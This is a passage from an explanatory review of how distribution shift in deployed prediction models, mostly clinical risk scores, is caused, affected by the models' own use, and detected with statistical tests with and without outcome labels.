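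Coding systems can change just as abruptly. A study of claims from over 18 million adults found that when American hospitals and insurers moved from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately shifted by more than 20%. When the US agency that runs Medicare introduced new codes and payment groups for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and reported mortality among sepsis patients fell. The most likely explanation is that hospitals began to record milder cases as sepsis, which would change the label for a model that predicts sepsis.

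A model can also depend on a hospital's routines. In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, when a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more informative than the result for up to 86% of tests. If a hospital made such a test part of a standard set of orders, a model that relied on when the test was ordered could raise the risk scores of patients who were no sicker than before.

Of these changes, only the spread of statins affected anyone's health. The others changed what hospitals measured or recorded. But a monitor that compares old records with new ones could react to any of them, or to a fault in the data pipeline.

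### What developers can foresee

Developers could foresee many of these changes. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, changes in populations, care and measurement are to be expected, and every prediction model has an expiry date, though usually an implicit one. Influenza rises every winter, a new coding system has a start date, and a hospital knows when it will replace a scanner. The size of the effect is harder to predict. A hospital could have known that new sepsis codes were coming and still not expected recorded cases of severe sepsis to almost triple.

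Other changes come without warning. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, relied too heavily on seasonal patterns and completely missed the H1N1 pandemic.

One alarm may have causes of both kinds. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. They simulated monitoring it from December 2019, and alarms went off in late 2020. They suggest three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the COVID-19 pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' general health. Only the department's decision could have been reported to the model's developers in advance.

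### When a prediction changes the outcome

All the causes so far, apart from adversaries, would operate even if nobody used the model. Fybish and Susnjak call such changes exogenous and call those that result from the model's deployment endogenous. A model is called performative if its predictions influence what they predict.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents illness in half of the 40. Among the other 900 patients, 10 fall ill.

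| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, fell ill | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged, stayed well | 60 | 80 |
| Not flagged, fell ill | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who fall ill, and sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flagged. Both have fallen, although the model has not changed and 20 people are better off. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a victim of its own success and warn that the apparent decline may lead clinicians to stop using it.

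The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the hospital runs out of the drug, 40 of the 100 flagged patients again fall ill and measured precision returns to 40%, which a team watching only precision would see as an improvement.

A model can also appear accurate because the harm it causes confirms its predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient is denied life support and dies. Similar patients are also excluded, and after retraining the model gives them a 0% chance. Even if life support improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will never show it.

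Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model's AUROC can rise even when its use harms patients. In their example, a centre used to give radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer, but now gives it only to the patients a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who no longer receive it die sooner than they would have with it, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model ranks patients more accurately than before.

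They also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If the model changes a group's treatment and the treatment works, the group's risk changes, and one fixed prediction can't match both the old risk and the new one. The proof covers a simple case with one two-valued feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. "Useless" is too strong, because a model that helped doctors stop giving a treatment with no effect on survival would stay calibrated and still spare patients the side effects.

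### Deployment as concept shift

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, argue that deployment can cause concept shift by itself. Their result is simplest when the features include everything that affects both treatment and outcome. The observed risk for patients with features x is then

P(y=1|x) = (1 − π(x)) μ₀(x) + π(x) μ₁(x),

where π(x) is the chance that such a patient gets treatment, μ₀(x) is the risk without treatment and μ₁(x) is the risk with it. Mishler and Dalmasso assume that the population and its response to treatment stay the same, so μ₀ and μ₁ are fixed. But the purpose of a risk score is to change who gets treatment, and that changes π. For the flagged patients, μ₀ is 40% and μ₁ is 20%. If doctors who used to treat none of them start to treat half, the observed risk falls to 30%, and if they treat everyone, it falls to 20%. P(x) stays the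 same and P(y|x) does not, which fits the X→Y form of Definition 4.

The argument holds whenever the model changes doctors' decisions and the treatment works. But if the developers include treatment as a feature, the same events count as covariate shift, because only the share of treated patients changes.

Mishler and Dalmasso focus mainly on fairness. In one of their examples, a model predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance without a loan and about 81% with one, and lenders at first approve 30% of them. The model predicts that these applicants will not become homeowners, which is right for 55% of both men and women. If lenders then approve 90% of low-income applicants of one sex, the prediction is right for only 24% of that group but still for 55% of the other. The model has become less fair by this measure even though the applicants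 are the same. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend predicting what would happen without the intervention, here the loan, because deployment doesn't change that.

Whether predictions affect outcomes at all is a question that an experiment can answer. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before any model exists and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If a share α₀ of people given a low-risk prediction and a share α₁ of those given a high-risk prediction have the outcome, their simplest formula for the size of each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

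N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

N is about 40 for shares of 40% and 20%, but about 4,000 for 6% and 5%, which is more than many hospitals could manage. Such formulas are described as giving the minimum for reliable detection, but at this size the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about twice as many people. In a hospital, the experiment would also mean giving doctors random warnings about real patients, which is hard to justify if the doctors might act on them.

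### Retraining on contaminated labels

Retraining on outcomes that a model has changed can undo the model's benefit. A new model trained on the 100 flagged patients will learn a risk of 20%. This is correct for patients who get treatment, but doctors may mistake it for the risk without treatment. If the alert threshold is 30%, the new model will stop flagging these patients, doctors will stop treating them, and the share who fall ill will return to 40%.

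The original training data may have had a milder form of the same problem. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* points out that doctors in ordinary practice typically treat patients according to perceived risk, with or without a model.

A model's use can contaminate the data later used to retrain it or to build other models. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reported on a simulation that used data from 130,000 critical care admissions. After one retraining, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. A mortality model built after a kidney injury model was in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models were in use, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

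The effect was smaller in a study of a deployed model. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining with different assumptions about how often an alert prevents the outcome. A prevention rate of 10% came closest to what they observed. They estimate that contamination changes the AUROC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the changes add up over time. The low prevention rate probably explains much of the difference from the earlier simulation. If treatment saved only a tenth of the 40 patients who would have fallen ill, 36 would still fall ill, and most labels would be the same as without the model.

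Colacci and colleagues also tried removing every patient who had an alert and then stayed well, because the alert might have kept them well. They report that this may help, but it is selection on the label and can badly distort the predicted risks. Of the 100 flagged patients, it would remove the 80 who stayed well and keep the 20 who fell ill, so the new model would learn that such patients always fall ill. The AUROC might not reveal this error, so anyone who uses this method should also check calibration.

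### Monitoring a model that doctors act on

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of ways to monitor such a model. It considers a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. If clinicians tend to follow up the patients with high predicted risk, measured precision will be too low and the negative predictive value (the share of patients labelled safe who do stay out of hospital) will be too high. Using only patients who had no follow-up doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to be the patients clinicians consider safest.

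The study compares three criteria for an alarm:

- the average precision or negative predictive value falls below a set level;
- either value falls below a set level within a chosen subgroup;
- the predicted risks are too extreme for some group of patients, meaning too close to 0 or 1.

Pairing each of the three criteria with two sources of data gives six procedures. One source is ordinary records, and the other is an experiment in which a weighted lottery decides who gets follow-up. In the experiment, each patient's chance of follow-up is known, so the monitor can give more weight to patients who received care that was unlikely for them. With ordinary records, the first two criteria need a preliminary study to estimate those chances. The third needs no weights because it compares each prediction with the outcome under the care the patient received.

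Feng and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 simulated patients and introduced a sudden shift at the 500th patient of the monitoring period. They varied which treatment option the shift affected, which patients it affected and whether it changed risks by 10 or 20 percentage points, giving 12 settings. They also tested a naive monitor that ignored the model's influence. This monitor raised an alarm fastest when the shift affected everyone, but only because measured precision had already dropped when the model came into use, and it was among the slowest in some other settings.

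Of the procedures that accounted for the model's influence, those that checked for extreme predictions were consistently the most likely to detect the shift, especially when it was small or affected fewer patients. The lottery sped up detection when the shift affected patients with follow-up but slowed it when the shift affected those without, because clinicians left more patients without follow-up than the lottery did. The study therefore suggests checking ordinary records for extreme predictions, which also requires the fewest resources of the options.

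That advice is reasonable for this case, but the simulation favoured it because the simulated shift raised low risks and lowered high ones. Such a shift makes a model's predictions too extreme, which is what the third criterion tests for. With ordinary records, the method also assumes that the monitoring team has recorded everything that affects both the clinicians' decisions and the outcome, and no one can verify this from the data. The study lists five other sources of bias that it did not simulate. One is that emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient because an earlier prediction was high, in which case the prediction itself affects the label.

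A simpler option, from the study of postoperative nausea, is to monitor only untreated patients but compare those with similar predicted risks. If clinicians base treatment only on predicted risk, the untreated patients at each level of risk are representative of everyone at that level. The method can also work if clinicians use other information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. When clinicians trust the model, they leave few high-risk patients untreated, so the method has less data. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues where the shift was largest among high-risk patients, greater trust generally delayed detection.

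## How is shift detected when outcomes are known?

If a hospital learns what happened to each patient, it can check its model by counting the errors. (We assume for now that treatment has not altered the outcomes.) It must then decide whether a higher count reflects a lasting change or random variation, and decide again whenever new outcomes come in. Statisticians treat this as a repeated hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model performs no worse than before, or that any decline is within a tolerance the hospital has chosen. An alarm goes off when the data make that hypothesis implausible.

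False alarms from such a monitor waste staff time and may lead to needless retraining, while late alarms leave doctors using bad scores for longer. For a given amount of data, a lower threshold triggers alarms earlier but also triggers more false ones.

### A control chart for errors

Factories have long used control charts, which track a measure of quality and signal when it leaves its normal range. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, applied the idea to a classifier's errors. Their Drift Detection Method (DDM) has four steps:

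1. After each outcome, compute p, the share of wrong predictions among the i cases so far, and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i), which is roughly how far chance alone moves p.
2. Remember the values p_min and s_min from the point where p + s was lowest.
3. When p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start storing cases.
4. When p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the cases stored since the warning.

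Suppose the lowest error rate was 10%, over 400 cases. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, so the warning comes when p + s reaches 13% and the alarm when it reaches 14.5%. If the true error rate then doubles to 20%, the alarm will typically go off after about 180 more cases.

After a rise to 13%, the sum p + s reaches the warning level after about 1,000 cases, but it peaks near 13.2% and, without a run of bad luck, never reaches the alarm level of 14.5%. A longer record lowers the alarm level. After 4,000 cases at 10%, it is 11.4%, and a rise to 13% triggers the alarm after about 2,050 cases. But the old cases dilute the average, so a jump to 20% takes about 420 cases to detect instead of 180.

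Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets and on Australian electricity prices. On one artificial dataset, where the two classes abruptly swapped places, DDM cut a decision tree's final error rate from 49% to 8%. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, did slightly worse with DDM on three of the eight artificial datasets. DDM raised no alarm on census data collected at a single point in time. Gama and colleagues take this as evidence that it resists false alarms, but a single dataset is weak evidence. They also describe the alarm level as 99% confidence, but this figure applies to a single comparison, and DDM makes one after every case.

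### Running sums and adaptive windows

Cumulative-sum tests suffer less from dilution because they add up only the excess errors. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, describe one called the Page–Hinkley test. Let x be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The test keeps the sum

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄ − δ),

where x̄ is the average error rate to date and δ is a rise the team is willing to tolerate. The alarm goes off when m_T exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ.

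If the error rate has long been 10% and δ = 0.05, each error raises the sum by 0.85 and each correct prediction lowers it by 0.15. While the error rate stays at 10%, the sum falls by an average of 0.05 per case and keeps reaching new lows. If the rate jumps to 20%, the sum rises by an average of 0.05 per case, and with λ = 5 the alarm goes off about 100 cases after the low point. False alarms occur on average once every few thousand cases.

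These settings would miss a rise to 13%, because the sum would still be falling. Lowering δ to 0.015 lets the test detect that rise in about 330 cases, but false alarms then occur every several hundred cases. Raising λ would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

Both methods compare new cases with a long average. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window W of recent errors and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

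ε = √( ln(4|W|/α) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it signals a change and drops the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, and α is the chance of a false alarm allowed at each step. (The survey uses twice this value of m, which makes the limit too narrow for the guarantee to hold.) The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length. That is useful because a short window tends to miss gradual changes and a long one reacts slowly to sudden ones.

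The formula is conservative. After 4,000 cases with a 10% error rate, and with α at 5%, ADWIN would need about 770 more cases to detect a jump to 20%. The limit uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity but doesn't account for how much the errors vary. Versions that use the observed variance can detect a change sooner.

No detector is best on every kind of data. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, compared 15 methods on six artificial data streams and two real ones. Among the control-chart methods, one based on Fisher's exact test had the best average AUROC on abrupt artificial changes but the worst on the real data. Khan and Sadaoui retrained the classifiers after each alarm and scored their predictions, so the results measure how useful the alarms were for retraining rather than how many were false.

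### How many outcomes a test needs

Every detector is limited by the number of outcomes. Suppose the hospital knows that the old error rate was p₀ and wants to test once whether it has risen to p₁. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power), it needs approximately

n = [ (1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

outcomes. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%.

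| Error rate rises from 10% to | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 69 |
| 13% | 670 |
| 11% | 5,700 |

In 670 cases, the hospital would expect 67 errors if the error rate had not changed and 87 if it had risen to 13%. It would raise the alarm at about 80. Detecting a rise a third as large takes roughly nine times as many outcomes, because the formula squares the difference. If the old rate is also estimated from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 1,400 cases to detect the rise to 13%.

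### When labels arrive late

At 20 patients a day, the hospital takes 34 days to score 670 patients. If the label is an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, the last outcome is known on day 64. By then the hospital has scored about 1,280 patients with the worse model.

Fraud labels can take even longer to arrive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days and concludes that DDM and ADWIN are inapplicable in their original form. That conclusion is a little strong, since a bank can run either detector on labels as they arrive, but an alarm would then reflect how the model performed months earlier.

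How useful a delayed label is depends on how fast the data drifts. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time the drift takes. At a ratio of 0.25, a label arrives before the new pattern has replaced the one that produced it. The old pattern is gone by the time the label arrives if the ratio is 2, and a model retrained on that label would learn a fraud scheme that fraudsters have already abandoned.

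In a simulation of a mental-health classifier, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) set an alarm for a fall of more than 5% in precision. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after performance declined, and with a one-week delay, it went off several steps later. With a one-month delay it never went off, but this mostly reflects the simulation's short length, since the delay took up 18 of its 20 steps.

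Delay can also bias the count. A patient who needs intensive care has a label at the moment of transfer, but a patient who doesn't has one only after the full 48 hours. If the hospital counts each case as soon as its label is known, the newest cases will all be patients who needed intensive care. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes the general point that a delay unrelated to the label or the model's decision only makes the estimate late, while any other delay can bias it. The hospital can avoid this bias by waiting until every patient scored on a given day has reached 48 hours, then counting them together.

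### Why daily testing needs a different threshold

The figure of 670 assumes one test, but a hospital will want to check every day. If it runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on each day's new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing all the accumulated data each day raises the risk more slowly, because the tests overlap, but the chance of a false alarm still approaches 100% as testing continues.

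One fix is to divide the 5% among the days. If testing continues indefinitely, the shares must shrink, for instance in proportion to 1/day², which leaves 0.003% for day 30. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that such corrections greatly reduce the tests' power because they ignore the overlap between the tests.

Their alternative is a time-uniform confidence bound. An ordinary 95% lower bound on the error rate has a 5% chance of being too high on the one occasion when someone computes it. A time-uniform bound has at most a 5% chance of ever being too high, however often anyone looks. The monitor computes an upper bound U on the old error rate from held-out labelled cases, and updates a lower bound L on the new rate as outcomes arrive. It raises an alarm when

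L > U + tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most the sum of the chances that each of the two bounds fails. The method assumes only that the loss is bounded and the cases are independent, so the shift can be of any type.

A test based on betting can be checked after every case and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) use such a test in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. For example, a gambler might start with 1 unit and bet that the error rate is above 10%. Each error multiplies the stake by 1.3, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.967. If the rate is exactly 10%, the game is fair, since 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 0.967 = 1. In a fair game, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely.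 If the true rate is 13%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 650 cases.

That is close to the 670 for a single test, so constant checking need not require much more data. But these multipliers are ideal only for a rise to exactly 13%. In practice, a team doesn't know the new rate and must adjust its bets as it goes, which slows detection.

Podkopaev and Ramdas took a network trained on clean handwritten digits, gave it several kinds of distorted image, and set the alarm for a 10-point rise in error. Only shifting the digits within the frame consistently triggered it, although people arguably notice that distortion least. A test for any change in the images could have reacted to all the distortions. In one of their simulations, 1,000 held-out cases put the upper bound on the old error rate about 2.5 points above its estimate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the new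 error rate had to be about 7.5 points above that estimate before the alarm went off.

When a monitor tracks average error since deployment, a long good period still delays detection of a later rise in error. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 cases and 20% afterwards, the average passes 15% only after another 1,000 cases. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a further delay before the alarm in an image task with one true label per step. The average error passed the limit at step 600, but the method from 2021 raised an alarm only at about step 800, even with a lenient 25% allowance for false alarms.

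Timans and colleagues test the current error rate instead of the average. Another option is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test does. The guarantee then becomes one on the average wait for a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ cases if each test has a false-alarm chance of δ. For δ = 5%, that is only 20 cases. To guarantee an average wait of 10,000 cases, the gambler's stake must reach 10,000 instead of 20 before an alarm is raised, and detecting a rise to 13% then takes about 2,000 cases.

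### Should valid tests be standard in healthcare?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that clinical monitoring should use tests like these. By "statistically valid" they mean methods with stated error rates and assumptions that others can reproduce, which regulators also need. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the American regulator, had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The true share may be higher, because the review studied gaps in what companies report, and some may monitor without saying so. They describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, so patients may come to harm before anyone notices a decline.

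One proposal is to test first for a change in the data and then, if there is one, for a fall in performance. The performance test can check whether the model has declined by more than a set amount since deployment, or whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. A model that drops from 95% to 89% accuracy fails the first test if the tolerance is 5 points, but passes the second if the minimum is 85%. A hospital has reason to run both, since a model can stay above the minimum while something is going wrong.

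The order of the two stages is questionable. The first test may react to harmless shifts. With many features, it may also lack the power to detect a harmful one, and then the performance test never runs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a study of deployed supply chain models in which every test for a change in distribution was highly significant, but none of the results mattered in practice. When outcomes are available, testing performance directly is safer.

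The main practical objection is the cost of labels. Dolin and colleagues reject continual learning, in which a model updates itself with each new batch, partly because it needs frequent labels and leaves no fixed version to audit. Their own performance tests also need labels, whose scarcity they list as an open problem. They suggest labelling only the most informative cases or using substitutes such as billing codes, though such substitutes may become less reliable over time. Their framework also assumes that cases within each period are independent, which would be false during an outbreak on one ward.

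Validity in this sense only limits false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The guarantee is useful only alongside a stated power or expected detection delay, and clinicians still have to decide how large a decline matters. Teams still have strong reason to state error rates, because a team that checks informally also trades false alarms against late ones, without knowing the rate of either.

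### What the overall error rate hides

Even a well-designed test on the error rate can miss serious harm. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) points out that DDM fails when changes in the two types of error offset each other. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients need intensive care, and a model misses 50 of them and wrongly flags 50 others. If it later misses 80 and wrongly flags 20, the error rate is still 10%, but 30 more patients per 1,000 go without a warning they need.

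Calibration needs its own monitor for a similar reason. Suppose the hospital counts a score above 50% as a prediction of intensive care. Its two-output model never gives a score above 30%, so it never predicts intensive care, and its error rate is the share of patients who need it. The treatment that halved everyone's risk would cut this error rate from 10% to 5% but leave the model poorly calibrated. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the Brier score, among other measures. This is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, and it would also seem to improve, from 0.080 to 0.050, because rarer outcomes are easier to predict.

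Comparing predicted and observed totals would reveal the problem, because the model predicts 100 intensive care patients per 1,000 and the hospital observes 50. A single test of that difference, with the same error rates as before, needs only about 170 patients. The hospital should compare the totals separately at each level of risk, because overestimates for some patients can cancel out underestimates for others.

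Averages can hide harm to a subgroup in the same way. If a group makes up 10% of patients and its error rate rises from 10% to 40%, the overall rate rises to 13%, which takes 670 outcomes to detect. A test on the group alone needs outcomes from about 13 of its members, or roughly the first 130 patients overall. Dolin and colleagues also propose comparing the joint distribution of features and correct predictions before and after deployment, which can reveal a decline in a subgroup that no one specified in advance. But that test can also signal a change when only the mix of patients changes, as it did when the cardiac unit opened.

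Running more monitors raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent subgroup tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The guarantee that Timans and colleagues prove holds over time for each monitor, but not across several monitors at once. Dividing the 5% equally among the 20 groups restores the overall 5% limit, but detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in one group then takes about 139 outcomes instead of 69. A hospital that sees 20 patients a day would need nearly two years to collect that many from a group that makes up 1% of its patients.

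## How is shift detected when outcomes are late or missing?

When the hospital scores a patient, it already has features such as the heart rate and laboratory results, but it may wait 30 days to learn whether the patient came back, and some labels never arrive. In the meantime, developers can compare the new features with reference data, the labelled records from training or from an earlier period when the model worked well. The null hypothesis is now that P(x) is the same in both sets. Rejecting it shows that the inputs have changed, which may or may not matter for the predictions.

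### Tests that compare new inputs with old

The simplest method tests each feature separately. For a numerical feature such as age, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the feature's cumulative distributions in the earlier and newer data. If 60% of the earlier patients were under 70 and only 45% of the newer ones are, the gap at age 70 is 15 percentage points. The test statistic is the largest gap at any age.

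As with subgroups, running more tests produces more false alarms unless the team divides the 5% false-alarm rate among them, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 50 features, the team tests each one at the 0.1% level. If the share of patients with a fast heart rate rises from 20% to 30%, a hospital that tests only heart rate needs about 140 new patients for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With the correction for 50 features, it needs about 290, or two weeks of admissions.

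Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features combine. For example, 20% of patients might have a fast heart rate and 20% might have low blood pressure in both the old and the new data. If the same patients had both signs in the old data, but different patients have each sign in the new data, no single-feature test will detect the shift.

A kernel test compares whole patients instead. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two cases are, for example k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and near 0 for distant ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages:

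MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If the two groups have the same distribution, a new patient is on average as similar to an old one as to another new one, and the terms cancel except for random variation. To see how large the value could be by chance, the developers shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recompute it each time. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of patients, since 1,000 old and 1,000 new patients form about two million pairs.

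Developers can also train a second model, called a domain classifier, to distinguish old cases from new ones. They train it on half of each set and test it on the other half. If it is right significantly more than 50% of the time, the sets differ. The team can then inspect the cases it most confidently labels as new. But splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the test, which makes small changes harder to detect. If heart rate were the only feature and the share of cases with a fast heart rate rose from 20% to 30%, even the best possible domain classifier would be right only 55% of the time, and the developers would need about 620 held-out cases to confirm that it beats guessing. They must also remove any feature that just records time, such as an admission number, because it separates any two periods perfectly.

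The last method, black box shift detection, tests the deployed model's outputs. Under prior probability shift, each class keeps its own distribution of risk scores, so a change in the mix of classes changes the overall distribution of scores, provided the model scores the classes differently. The method replaces 50 tests on features with one test on the risk score, and it isn't affected by changes in features the model doesn't use.

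### Which test works best?

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the first broad comparison of these methods in *Failing Loudly*. They used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and altered the test data by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing part of one class, or making small changes designed to fool the classifier. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected at the 5% significance level.

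| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on every pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The output test did best overall, even for shifts that violated its assumption that P(x|y) stays fixed. The size of the shift affected detection more than the choice of method did. With the output test, 20 images were enough to detect 54% of large shifts, but detecting the same share of small shifts took 10,000.

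Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In a collection of photographed objects, the old images showed each object from one side and the new images from the other. The tests found the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a harmless shift between MNIST's training and test sets, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on them gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion.

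The ranking of methods changes for tabular data, which most deployed models use. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) applied 10 types of simulated shift to 21 tabular datasets. Plain per-feature tests and the domain classifier were among the most accurate single methods, probably because a single column, such as age, is meaningful by itself, unlike a single pixel. Output tests and feature tests caught different shifts, and the most accurate detector combined the two. The output test also lost power when the underlying model was weak, which is a drawback in a monitor meant to find failing models.

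Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also found the Bonferroni correction too cautious. A two-class model's probabilities add up to 1, so testing both classes repeats the same test, and the correction lowers the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to 2.5%. Correlated features have a similar effect. To fix this, they split the reference data at random 100 times, run the detector on each split, and set the alarm at the level that only 5% of the splits reach. A hospital could do this before deployment.

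Detection still depends on sample size in later software. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a classifier on one set of aerial photographs and applied it to another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They ran several open-source detectors on batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift consistently even in batches of 16, but a test based on Hellinger distance rarely detected it in small batches. Methods that scored each image individually separated the two sets only moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77.

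### What no test can detect without labels

All of these methods use only x and the model's output f(x). In an X→Y problem, pure concept shift changes P(y|x) but not P(x). The model hasn't changed either, so the distribution of f(x) also stays the same. For example, after the new treatment halved every patient's risk, the hospital would see the same heart rates and scores as before, and any label-free test would raise an alarm only as often as it does by chance. More unlabeled data or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because only the outcomes could reveal the change.

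*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) reports that, in simulated data streams, a domain classifier detected a pure covariate shift within 1,000 cases but missed every change in the labelling rule.

Detecting shift without labels is more promising in a Y→X problem. P(x) is the sum of P(x|y)P(y) over the classes, so a change in how one class looks usually changes P(x) too. P(x) stays the same if the changes cancel, as when two equally common classes swap feature distributions. The change in P(x) can also be small if the class is rare. Suppose intensive care patients make up 10% of all patients, and an infection changes so that 40% of them have a fast heart rate, down from 60%. The overall share with a fast heart rate drops only from 20% to 18%. Detecting that takes about 3,100 patients, or five months at 20 a day. With labels, the hospital could look for the change among intensive care patients alone.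 It would need about 47 of them, who would arrive within 24 days.

Monitoring inputs alone can miss changes in P(y|x), which is a bigger problem for some kinds of data than others. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in image data mostly affect P(x), because people label the same picture the same way everywhere. Changes in P(y|x) are common in tabular data, such as hospital records and loan applications, because tables often lack variables that affect the outcome.

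Sometimes the missing variable is recorded even though the model doesn't use it. When older patients became the majority of those with a fast heart rate, the group's risk rose but the heart rates and scores stayed the same. Tests on the model's inputs and outputs would miss this change, but a test on these patients' ages would detect it. A hospital should therefore also monitor variables that plausibly affect the outcome but are not in the model.

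### Estimating the error rate by importance weighting

A team that has detected a change in P(x) wants to know what it does to performance. Importance weighting answers this with old labels. It takes the weights that developers use to reweight training cases, w(x) = P_new(x)/P_ref(x), and applies them to the model's errors on the reference data. The estimated error rate on the new data is the weighted average

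(1/n) Σ w(x_i) L(y_i, f(x_i)).

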